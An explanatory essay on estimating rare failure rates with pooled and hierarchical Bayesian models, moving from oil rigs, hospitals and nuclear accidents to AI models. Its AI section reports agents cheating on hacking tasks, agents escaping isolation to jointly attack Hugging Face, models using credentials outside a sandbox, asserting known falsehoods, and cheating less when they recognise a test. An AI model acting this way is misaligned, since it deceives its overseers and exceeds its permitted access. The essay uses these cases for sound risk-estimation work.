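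The abstracts of the oil-spill study and the Gulf blowout study report no test against later accidents. Deepwater Horizon cannot serve as such a test, because Yang and colleagues already knew about it when they chose their case. The studies show that an analyst can fit such models to real drilling data, but they give little reason to trust a particular forecast.

El-Gheriani (2017), in *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties*, points out that the blowout figures in earlier Gulf studies included blowouts caused by ship collisions, storms and hurricanes. A model that starts with a kick does not describe those accidents. The precursor data also came from different types of wells during different activities, so the barriers were not always the same.

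Analysts can partly test an estimator on simulated data, where they know the true rate, instead of waiting decades for more accidents. Bier and Yi (1995) compared several estimators this way in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*. In *Estimating treatment effects on rates of rare events using precursor data* (2019), Gelman answered a reader's question about rare outcomes in early childhood, such as maltreatment. He also suggested starting with simulated data, and modelling many outcomes and precursors together with informative priors.

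### Pooling across industries

El-Ghariani, Khan and colleagues (2017), in *Major accident modelling using spare data*, propose a much wider comparison group for offshore operators that have too little data on a cause or a barrier. The group would include data from other regions, operating conditions and industries, such as chemicals, nuclear power or mining.

This assumes that the failure rates of pumps in mines and pumps on oil rigs, for example, are exchangeable. Engineers usually know of differences that violate this assumption, such as each pump's exposure to salt, grit or vibration, so the model needs a covariate for the industry or the operating conditions. The industries must also define a leak in the same way.

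The worked example, set out in full in El-Gheriani's thesis, is a gas leak and fire modelled on the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Four causes can contribute to a leak, including a failed pump and poor communication. Four barriers then stand between the leak and the loss of the rig with its crew. The analysis uses a gamma-Poisson model for each cause and a beta-binomial model for each barrier, and multiplies the results:

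0.0707 × 0.408 × 0.297 × 0.322 × 0.159 ≈ 0.0004

The first number is the probability of a leak and the others are the barriers' failure probabilities.

El-Gheriani argues that the hierarchical model improves on averaging the sources. The barrier data are assumed, so there is no true value to compare the estimates with. The last column below adds a simpler alternative, complete pooling of all 31 leaks.

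| Barrier | Average of the sources' success rates | Hierarchical model | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding ignition | 73% | 59% | 58% |
| Limiting the spill | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Preventing escalation | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| Evacuation | 82% | 84% | 84% |

The plain average does badly on ignition because it gives a source with one leak as much weight as a source with six. Complete pooling fixes this with a single division, and its estimates are within about one percentage point of the hierarchical model's on every barrier. The example is a fair argument against averaging percentages from sources of different sizes, but it provides little evidence about whether hierarchical pooling across industries works. The hierarchical model does at least show how uncertain the success rates are.

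Another weakness of the barrier counts is that each barrier's success rate is calculated over all the leaks, while the chain calculation requires its success rate in leaks where the earlier barriers have failed. Evacuating a rig after a small leak that never ignites is much easier than evacuating one that is on fire.

### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the barriers' average failure probabilities can give the wrong probability that they all fail, even when each average is correct. Suppose every site in a group has two barriers, which fail independently within any one site. Half the sites are well run, and each of their barriers fails 1% of the time. The other half are badly run, and each of their barriers fails 20% of the time.

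Both barriers fail together 0.01% of the time at a good site and 4% of the time at a bad one, for an average of 2.0%. Each barrier fails 10.5% of the time on average, and multiplying 10.5% by 10.5% gives only 1.1%, which understates the risk by almost half.

This happens because a barrier failure is evidence about the site. Once one barrier has failed, there is a 95% chance that the site is bad, and the probability that the other barrier fails rises from 10.5% to 19%. The error grows with more barriers. The true average is 3.5 times the product of the averages with three such barriers, and 6.6 times with four. If bad sites also have more initiating events, the error grows further.

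*An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (Yi and Bier, 1998) addresses this problem for nuclear precursors, using the example of a single safety system under normal and accident conditions. The system's two failure probabilities will generally differ, because the accident may affect the equipment. But they are almost certainly correlated, since the same components have to work in both cases. Routine tests therefore give the analyst partial information about how the system would perform in an accident.

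Yi and Bier represented this with copulas, which join probability distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen degree of dependence. They demonstrated the method on hypothetical data. Yu, Khan and Veitch (2017), in *A Flexible Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling Technique for Risk Analysis of Major Accidents*, also allowed the parameters of a hierarchical model to depend on each other, and included a marine and offshore case study.

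A simpler way to model good and bad sites is to give each site one quality term that affects all its barriers:

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aⱼ + uᵢ

Here pᵢⱼ is the failure probability of barrier j at site i, aⱼ describes how reliable that type of barrier is, and uᵢ describes the site. A high uᵢ makes every barrier at the site more likely to fail. The analyst estimates the spread of uᵢ from the data, so a failed alarm at a site also raises the estimated failure probability of that site's valve.

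This only works if the records say which site each event came from. Without that label, an analyst would have to notice that the second barrier fails in 19% of the cases where the first has failed, instead of 10.5%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 120 failures of the first barrier, and so more than 1,100 initiating events. With the label, 20 demands on one barrier at each site would separate most good sites from bad ones, because a good site has a 98% chance of at most one failure in 20 and a bad site has a 7% chance.

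A site term does not cover a single cause that disables several barriers at once. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami left the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant with only one of its four external power lines working. Wheatley and colleagues note that this line allowed the operators to keep control, whereas operators at neighbouring Fukushima Daiichi lost it. An analyst who treated the four lines as independent would have thought losing three at once almost impossible. Shared causes like this need a separate branch in the event tree, with their own initiating rate.

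### Carrying a ratio from one system to another

Sometimes an analyst has near-miss data for a new system but no accidents. It is tempting to borrow the ratio of accidents to near misses from an older system and multiply. When all accidents pass through the precursor, the ratio is

accidents per recorded precursor = (probability that the remaining barriers fail) / (share of precursors recorded)

The ratio therefore carries over only if the remaining barriers are equally reliable and both systems record the same share of precursors. Accidents must also develop in the same ways in both systems, because an accident that happens without the precursor raises the accident count but not the near-miss count.

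Reporting is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose 1% of near misses become accidents in both systems, but the old system's operator records half of its near misses and the new system's operator records a tenth. The old system will have two accidents per 100 recorded near misses. Applying that ratio to the new system's records gives one-fifth of its true accident rate. The estimate would also rise if the new operator started reporting more carefully, even if the true rate stayed the same. AI incident records have this problem too.

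US nuclear plants are legally required to report, and the NRC has inspectors at every plant, so Sattison considers their compliance virtually complete. Even there, the definition of a precursor has changed. The programme listed 63 precursors in 1987 and 32 in 1988, but only 33 of the 63 had a conditional core damage probability above one in a million. From 1987, the main reports left out events below that threshold. Because of this and other changes to screening and modelling, Sattison warns against using the programme's reports to infer trends in overall risk.

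Better barriers also change the ratio. Using the same selection criteria as for 1969–1979, the programme found 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981, so they were no rarer than before. Yet the estimated rate of core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years in the earlier period to 0.16. Sattison credits more reliable systems, extra protective features and fewer linked failures. Part of the drop may also come from Three Mile Island, which counted as a full accident in the earlier period. Either way, an analyst who applied the 1970s ratio to the 1980s would have greatly overestimated the risk.

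Changes can also be gradual. Halim (2019) studied 137 fires on the US outer continental shelf and found that the failure rates of the contributing factors changed over time. A ratio averaged over a long period may not describe the system at any given time.

Wheatley and colleagues had to borrow ratios to compare reactors in different regions. For events outside the United States, they converted each score on the International Nuclear Event Scale, a public severity rating, into a rough probability of core damage. The estimated rates of core damage since Three Mile Island are similar for the United States and for a group made up of northern and western Europe and Canada, at around one per 10,000 reactor-years. They call the converted probabilities very imprecise. An analyst who has to borrow a ratio like this should treat it as a discounted prior for the missing links, so that the new system's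 own data can correct it.

Borrowing another industry's method is safer than borrowing its numbers. *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Cooke, Ross and Stern, 2011) recommends that offshore regulators adopt the nuclear approach, partly because they can obtain the necessary operating data. They would draw event trees for wells and estimate the probability of each branch from drilling records.

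Different routes to an accident are the hardest to allow for, because the analyst may not know that they exist. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010 did not appear in the NRC's risk models. Before Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open at other reactors. The National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors* explains that few if any engineers would have believed that operators could fail to recognise the symptoms, so they had little reason to count those events as precursors to a meltdown. The same chapter reports about half a dozen recorded precursors to the fatal Concorde crash, involving burst tyres or objects on the runway. These cannot give a reliable ratio of accidents to precursors, because nobody knows how many times Concorde took off past unnoticed debris.

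## Checking a pooled estimate and recognising when it fails

A pooled model will produce an estimate even when its assumptions are wrong. A single system's record is usually too short to reveal the error, so the analyst has to check for it across the whole group.

### Shrinkage that hides bad systems

In 2007 Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began publishing hospitals' death rates on its Hospital Compare website, including the share of heart attack patients who die within 30 days. Many hospitals treat only a few such patients a year, so Medicare used a hierarchical model. The model adjusted for each patient's age and illnesses, then treated the remaining differences between hospitals as draws from a single normal distribution.

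In *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, Silber (2019) calculated how much weight each hospital's own deaths received in its pooled estimate. The weight was about 5% for the smallest hospitals and generally below 50% even for very large ones. The rest of the weight went to the national average, so nearly every small hospital looked average.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that the model significantly underestimated deaths at small-volume hospitals. Hospitals that treat few heart attacks tend to have worse results, but the model had no term for volume, so it shrank their estimates toward the national average. It shrank them more than those of other hospitals, even though the average described them worst.

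George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, exposed the error by combining the results of small hospitals. They fitted several models to two years of data and used them to predict deaths in the following six months. In those months, the 747 hospitals with the fewest cases treated 1,302 heart attack patients, an average of fewer than two each. These patients were older and sicker than most, so the researchers matched each one with five similar patients at the busiest hospitals.

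| | Lowest-volume hospitals | Similar patients at highest-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted after adding volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted about 301 deaths at the small hospitals, but 369 patients died. Chance would typically move that total by about 15 deaths, so it does not explain the gap.

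Analysts can check any pooled estimate by grouping the systems according to a characteristic that the model leaves out, such as exposure, age or developer, and comparing predicted and actual failures in each group. If the totals disagree, they can add the characteristic as a covariate, so that each system's estimate shrinks towards the average for similar systems.

The dispute was about what to shrink towards, but the case for shrinkage itself is strong. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a review for Medicare, points out that a hospital with two heart attack patients can only have a raw death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, while hospitals' true rates almost certainly lie between 5% and 25%.

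Raw rates can also greatly exaggerate real differences. *The volume-outcome relationship among severely injured patients* reports observed death rates from 4.7% to 15.0% at English major trauma centres. Under its model, the odds of death at nearly all centres were within 3% of the average, but that range seems to treat a variance of 0.015 as a standard deviation. If 0.015 is the variance, the odds at nearly all centres run from about 21% below average to 27% above, which is still much narrower than the range of the raw rates.

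Ash and colleagues were more cautious about adding volume to Medicare's model. A good small hospital would be pulled towards a bad average unless the model also included whatever makes it good. Low volume may result from poor care, if patients have learned to go elsewhere. It may also be a sign that the model has not fully adjusted for how sick the patients are. Ash and colleagues recommended further study and suggested that using volume from earlier years would be less of a problem. George and colleagues later found that death rates were also strongly associated with a hospital's number of beds, which past results are much less likely to affect.

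The model's covariates should not change the standard a system has to meet. Ash and colleagues would let a hospital's characteristics influence its estimated death rate, but not the national rate used for comparison. Otherwise a small hospital would look acceptable merely because it was typical of small hospitals.

### Two populations in one group

Suppose that 18 of 20 systems each fail once per 100 years on average, and the other two each fail once a year. If an analyst fits one bell curve to the rates on a logarithmic scale, its centre will be about one failure per 63 years. The curve will give very little probability to rates near once a year, even though two of the 20 systems fail that often.

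The table compares this curve with two alternatives. One is a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with much heavier tails. It is centred on the good systems, and the middle half of its probability covers a threefold range. The other is a mixture of the two true populations. The last column is for a new system that fails twice in its first two years.

| Assumed population | Chance that a new system's rate exceeds 0.5 per year | Estimated rate after two failures in two years |
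|---|---|---|
| Single bell curve | 0.6% | 0.32 per year |
| Heavy-tailed curve | 4% | 0.72 per year |
| Mixture of two populations | 10% | 0.99 per year |

The new system almost certainly belongs with the bad ones, but the single curve estimates its rate at only a third of their true rate. The heavy-tailed curve shrinks the estimates for ordinary systems strongly and changes those for extreme systems little. However, its mean forecast for a system with no record is infinite, so the analyst has to set a physical upper limit on the rate. The mixture does best here because it was given the right answer in advance. With only two bad systems in 20, the data would be consistent with a bad share of anywhere from 1% to 32%.

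Ash and colleagues recommended that Medicare consider replacing its single normal distribution with more flexible priors, including heavy-tailed and mixture priors. The usual signs that a single normal distribution fits poorly are a gap in the plotted rates or several systems whose rates would be very unlikely under the fitted curve. If failures are rare, though, the bad systems may not have failed yet, and the group will look like a single population.

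Nuclear accidents show how hard it is to confirm that extreme events belong to a separate population. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), the four largest radiation releases, from Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, formed a cluster at least 100 times above the rest. A mixture model fitted significantly better than a single distribution (p = 0.04) and gave each of the four at least a 94% chance of belonging to a separate group.

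That is suggestive, but the model used only 15 accidents, and the test was run because a cluster was already visible. A related test on the accidents' financial cost gave p-values of around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are a separate class, but notes that its tests lose power for the 20 largest events.

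### Failures with a shared cause

The basic gamma-Poisson model assumes that once the rates are known, one system's failures are independent of another's. But a storm or a bad batch of parts can make many systems fail together, and so can similar training data among AI models.

Suppose 20 plants in one region each operate for ten years, and a single storm cuts off the power to all of them. An analyst who treats the plants as independent counts 20 losses in 200 plant-years, which gives a rate of 0.1 per year with a 90% interval from 0.07 to 0.15. Counting the storm as one event in ten years gives the same rate, but the 90% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.47.

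A hierarchical model can make this worse. Each plant has exactly one loss, so the plants look more alike than chance alone would make them. The model then estimates, with little uncertainty, that the plants barely differ, and it pools their data almost completely.

Weaker dependence also matters. If m systems run for the same n periods, and the correlation between any two systems' outcomes in a period is ρ, the effective amount of data is

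mn / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 plants, ten years and a correlation of only 0.1, the 200 plant-years carry as much information about the average rate as 69 independent ones.

Failures that cluster in time are the clearest warning of a shared cause, so the analyst needs dates as well as totals. The analyst can then count shared events separately and measure exposure in units that fit the cause, such as years of regional weather for storms. If the causes are less distinct, the analyst can add a term for each period that raises or lowers every system's rate together. Exposure must also fit the cause when there are no failures, because ten years without a regional storm is only ten years of evidence about storms, however many plants were running.

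### Rates that change over time

Learning, ageing and redesign can change failure rates. When rates have been falling, as they had for the pumps that Gribok and colleagues studied, an average over the whole record overestimates the current rate.

An analyst can look for drift by plotting cumulative failures against cumulative exposure, where a change in the rate appears as a bend. Plotting failures against calendar time can mislead when exposure is changing. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted 0.55 civil nuclear incidents per year in the industry's early decades, 3.6 per year between Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl, and slightly over two per year since. The number of reactors was growing quickly, so the rise in incidents need not mean that nuclear power became more dangerous. Wheatley and colleagues divided the number of costly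 accidents by the number of operating reactors and found that the rate had fallen since the 1970s.

The simplest remedy is to use only recent data. An analyst can also fit a trend, or give older data less weight by multiplying the accumulated failures and exposure by a number ω below 1 each year before adding the new data. If ω is 0.814, a value from the nuclear dispute described below, ten-year-old data keep 13% of their original weight.

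A covariate's effect can also change over time. A model that adjusts for volume using old data will make small hospitals look worse than they are if their outcomes have since improved to match those of larger hospitals. In *The CABG Surgery Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Marcin, Li and colleagues studied how the link between volume and outcomes in heart bypass surgery changed in California between 1998 and 2004. Reporting went from voluntary to mandatory during those years, so they also examined how far the link depended on which hospitals took part.

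Drift is hard to detect when failures are rare. Suppose a rate halves midway through the record. With ten failures in total, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the change about 10% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 70 failures.

### Simulation, leave-one-out checks and forecasts

An analyst can also check a model without knowing in advance what might be wrong. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws failure rates from the fitted model, uses them to simulate each system's failures over its real exposure, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real data look unusual among the simulated datasets, the model has missed something.

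The result depends on which feature of the data the analyst compares. Almost any fitted model will reproduce the total number of failures, because the fit used that total. More useful features include the number of systems without failures, the worst system's count, and the share of failures among systems with little exposure. Medicare's model would have reproduced the national death rate but not the deaths at small hospitals.

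The 23 sources of data on offsite power losses show how weak such a check can be. If each source had the average exposure of 14.4 years, the gamma-Poisson model with α = 2.1 and β = 23 would predict 8.3 sources without a loss, and complete pooling would predict 6.5. Eight sources actually had no losses, a result either model could easily produce.

Posterior predictive checks are also lenient because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. In a leave-one-out check, the analyst instead refits the model without one system and predicts that system's failures, repeating this for every system. The source with five losses in 21.5 years is an obvious one to check. Under the model fitted to all 23 sources, the chance of five or more losses in that time is 10%. Refitting without that source would lower the figure somewhat, but one such source among 23 is no cause for concern.

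This check is useless if no system has ever failed, because each refitted model can predict a rate of zero and match the record of the system left out. The check can also miss shared causes. If a storm hit several systems, leaving one out still leaves the storm in the other systems' records. Leaving out a whole region, developer or year at a time is a better test.

Comparing forecasts with later events is the hardest test to pass by chance, if the analyst records the forecast first. The table assumes independent failures and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

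| Failures forecast for the whole group | Failures needed to raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is double | Chance of an alarm if it is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 14% | 99% |
| 3 | 7 | 39% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 16 | 84% | almost 100% |

For a failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks, the bottom row would require 100,000 tasks across the group. With fewer tasks, an analyst can rule out a gross underestimate but not a twofold one. Showing that an estimate is too high also takes many tasks, because seeing no failures is unsurprising until the estimate predicts about three. Analysts can use precursors to test the early steps towards an accident more quickly, but not the last barrier.

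### The dispute over worldwide nuclear accident records

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, a French newspaper published an article arguing that a nuclear accident in Europe was certain within 30 years. The argument was based on a rate of four reactor explosions, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. Multiplying that rate by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years gives 1.22.

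Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, objected that 1.22 cannot be a probability because it exceeds one. It is an expected number of accidents, which would mean a 71% chance of at least one if accidents were independent. But the three explosions at Fukushima had a shared cause, and counting them as one accident lowers the chance to 46%.

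Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also counted Fukushima once, but they defined an accident more broadly, as any partial or complete core melt. That gave them ten accidents since 1959, in about 15,000 reactor-years. They estimated the rate with four models, with and without the 2011 data.

| Model | One core melt per this many reactor-years, up to 2010 | Including 2011 | Increase in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
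| Constant rate | 1,600 | 1,500 | 8% |
| Constant rate with a prior from plant risk assessments | 2,500 | 2,300 | 8% |
| Steady trend over time | 103,000 | 31,000 | 3.3 times |
| Older data discounted (ω = 0.814) | 23,000 | 500 | 44 times |

After Fukushima, the same ten accidents give rates that differ by a factor of about 60, depending on whether the model includes a time trend. If the rate is constant, one more accident hardly changes the estimate. In the trend model, the rate halves every six years, so by 2011 the early accidents are nearly irrelevant to the estimate and Fukushima is very unexpected.

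Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the discounted model, but its results need care. Their abstract gives a tenfold increase in risk, while their estimates imply a 44-fold increase. With about 433 reactors running and a discount factor ω of 0.814, the standard form of this model effectively uses only about 2,300 reactor-years of data, so one recent accident should give a rate of about one per 2,300 reactor-years. The published rate is more than four times as high.

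They also interpret the low value of ω as evidence that accidents are not independent. But this model had no separate trend term, and a steady fall in the rate would also favour discounting old data, even if accidents were independent.

The estimated accident rate depends as much on the definition of an accident as on the model. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque mention a list of 67 nuclear accidents of many kinds, which would give about one per 220 reactor-years. Counting only Chernobyl and Fukushima gives one per 7,500 reactor-years. The broader list provides more data but is less informative about catastrophes.

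Wheatley and colleagues defined accidents by cost. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014 and estimated that accidents costing at least $20 million now occur 0.002 to 0.003 times per reactor per year, or about once a year worldwide. A model with separate trends before and after Chernobyl fitted better than one with a single continuous trend. They found no significant further decline after Chernobyl, so extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the current rate. Average rates also differed between regions by up to a factor of three.

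This figure is not comparable with a core-melt rate, because many expensive accidents involve no core melt. The database also covers mines, transport and fuel plants, while the exposure includes only reactors. Since the database draws on published reports in English, its coverage probably varies by country and period. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that after Three Mile Island, better safety reduced the number of accidents while more small ones were reported. If so, the true rate fell faster than the recorded rate.

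Their forecasts of disasters are much less certain than their estimate of the accident rate. Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents, so estimates of future losses depend heavily on a few events. They estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, but call the uncertainty tremendous.

Plant-by-plant risk assessments, which build up each reactor's accident rate from its possible failures, usually give much lower rates than the historical record. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite a 1990 study of five US plants that averaged one core-damage accident per 11,000 reactor-years, and a 2008 industry figure of one per 50,000. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, puts the gap between such assessments and the historical record at a factor of 10 to 100. According to *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks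 of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016), a world with 400 reactors would have a major accident every 25 years at the rate past events suggest, but every 2,500 years at the rate from plant assessments.

Critics take the gap as evidence that the assessments are far too optimistic. According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists in plant risk assessment reply that most studies cover only some hazards and often leave out external events such as earthquakes. These omissions explain part of the gap but are hardly reassuring, since an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident. The comparison is also uneven, because half of the ten core melts happened before 1970, some in experimental reactors, while the assessments describe later American plants.

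A fairer comparison would use recent accidents, but there are too few. From 1990 to 2011, the world's reactors ran for roughly 9,500 reactor-years and had one core-melt accident, Fukushima. If such accidents happened once per 11,000 reactor-years on average, the chance of at least one in that period would be 58%, compared with 17% at one per 50,000. The record is therefore consistent with both assessments.

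If the count starts in 1986 instead, it also includes Chernobyl and a 1989 accident at Greifswald in East Germany, for a total of three accidents in about 11,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more accidents is then 8% at the higher rate and about 0.15% at the lower one. So whether the record is inconsistent with the 2008 figure depends on whether those two Soviet-designed reactors belong in a comparison group for American plants.

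## Which AI models and developers are alike enough to pool

AI developers release new models every few months, so a model has usually built up only a short record when its successor arrives. An analyst who needs a failure rate for the successor has to borrow data. The possible sources range from other copies of the same model to technologies that contain no AI at all. The table lists them from closest to most distant. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they largely determine its behaviour.)

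| Comparison group | What the systems share | What differs | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments of one model | Weights, training, developer | Prompts, tools, safeguards, users | A rate, if tasks and safeguards match |
| Successive models from one developer | Organisation, much of the training method and safeguards | Weights, capability | A rate, weakened by doubt about whether the successor is worse |
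| Models from different developers | Similar architectures, much public training data | Weights, later training, safeguards, organisation | Mainly the between-system spread |
| Rockets, nuclear plants, conventional software | Some engineering practices | Nearly everything else | Methods and at most a rough prior |

### Deployments of one model

Two products can have identical weights and still fail at different rates. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

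When those safeguards block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos's failure rate on such requests is therefore a poor guide to Fable's, because the answers come from different weights. On ordinary coding tasks, the safeguards rarely intervene, so Mythos's rate should apply to Fable too.

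The prompt can matter as much as the safeguards. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Stricter prompts cut the same models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, about a fivefold drop in the odds, although four models cheated more when told not to.

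Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this with a hierarchical model of test results for 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. In simplified form, their model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = overall level + task + AI model + scaffold + interactions

Here p is the probability that an agent completes a task, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Each term after the overall level is a draw from a normal distribution.

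On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored at least 0.94 on every benchmark. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding tasks does little to fix this, because even with unlimited tasks the score for models cannot exceed

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(pairing) / number of scaffolds]

where σ²(pairing) measures how much some models benefit from particular scaffolds. If pairings vary as much as models do and the test uses two scaffolds, the ceiling is 0.67. Hardy and colleagues measured success at tasks, not safety failures, but there is no obvious reason why failures should depend less on the scaffold. The system whose rate an analyst estimates should therefore be the model together with its prompt, scaffold and safeguards.

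Running many copies of a model also provides less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

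The agents shared their weights, their test and a message board, so their runs were not independent. With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, 1,200 runs carry as much information about the average failure rate as ten independent ones. An analyst who treated the runs as independent would therefore greatly overstate the precision of the 58% failure rate.

### Successive versions from one developer

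Engineers of safety-critical software have a similar problem when they replace a program that has a long, clean record, since one changed line can introduce a serious fault. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao analysed this case in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020). In their approach, the old system's record counts as evidence for the new system only through the assessor's stated confidence that the new one is no worse.

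Call that confidence c. The new rate can exceed a limit x only if the old rate exceeds it too or the new system is worse than the old one, so

P(new rate > x) ≤ P(old rate > x) + (1 − c)

Suppose an old model has completed 30,000 tasks without a failure, and the analyst is 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the analyst is also 90% confident that the successor is no worse, then the analyst can be at least 85% confident that the successor's rate is below 1 in 10,000 too.

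This is useful if the safety criterion is a confidence level, but much less so if it is an average rate. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues showed in 2011 that when an assessor has doubt d about a claim that the failure probability is below y, the probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as

d + y − d·y

If the analyst is 99% confident that the successor fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a cautious estimate of its failure rate is about 1 in 100. Almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt, because if the analyst is wrong, the successor could fail every time. A short test of the successor helps by limiting how bad it could be. If the analyst could rule out any rate above 1 in 100, the doubt would add only about 1 in 10,000 to the estimate.

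The analyst might instead use the old system's failure-rate distribution as a prior and update it with tests of the new system. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this gives optimistic results even if the new system is certain to be better. Suppose an old model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Its successor is never worse, because it improves the rate to 1 in 500 if the old rate was 1 in 100 and matches the old rate otherwise. Both rows of the table use the same 500 tasks, completed without a failure.

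| Prior for the successor | Expected failures per 10,000 tasks before testing | After 500 tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's distribution, reused | 50 | 0.8 |
| Bad case improved to 1 in 500 | 10 | 5.5 |

The analyst who reused the old distribution started with the higher estimate but finished with one about seven times too low. Completing 500 tasks without a failure is very unlikely if the failure rate is 1 in 100, but it happens more than a third of the time if the rate is 1 in 500. The test can therefore miss a moderately bad successor even though it would have exposed a very bad one.

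Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The analyst states only a few beliefs, considers every prior that fits them and reports the worst result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes its use for systems whose tendency to fail in a new situation is "no worse" than in the old one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. The results are often discouraging, but a reviewer can see which beliefs they depend on.

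AI developers already make inheritance arguments, though they seldom give c a numerical value. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model, starts from an earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions. It then argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic bases its judgements about each small increase in risk on "vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

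Newer models are not reliably safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An analyst therefore needs a separate c for each kind of failure.

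A developer's track record can provide a starting value for c. If each of the developer's last ten models was no worse than its predecessor on some measure, the Jeffreys prior gives a 4.5% chance that the next one will be worse, so c is about 95%. Reaching 99.99% this way would take about 5,000 successive models, each no worse than the last. Higher confidence has to come from evidence about the particular change, such as evidence that the new model differs from the old one only in a well-understood safeguard.

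The severe incidents reported in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* all involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, from before some of Anthropic's most effective training interventions. Anthropic can reasonably argue for giving those incidents less weight, but discarding them would assume that the interventions worked. The FAA takes a similar view of rockets repaired after an accident.

A successor may also improve in tests but not in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a 2026 post, the blogger peralice added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers one artificial task. If the pattern is general, comparing the two models in tests they can recognise would make the successor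 look far better than it is when nobody appears to be testing it.

### Predicting a fourth model from three

Anthropic's tests show how much a failure rate can vary among one company's models. The tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Pogorelec reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files outside its permitted area.

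| Model | Rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | −0.45 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | −3.38 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | −3.44 |

Suppose an analyst treats these as three draws from a normal distribution on the log-odds scale and ignores sampling error. The average is −2.42 and the standard deviation is 1.71. With a flat prior on the mean and the usual 1/σ prior on the spread, the 90% prediction for a fourth model is

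−2.42 ± 2.92 × 1.71 × √(1 + 1/3) = −2.42 ± 5.77

This range is about 0.03% to 97% when converted back to rates. Three models are too few to estimate the spread reliably, so the calculation has to allow for the true spread being much larger than the estimate. That is why it uses a multiplier of 2.92, from Student's t distribution, instead of the 1.64 it would use if the analyst knew the spread exactly.

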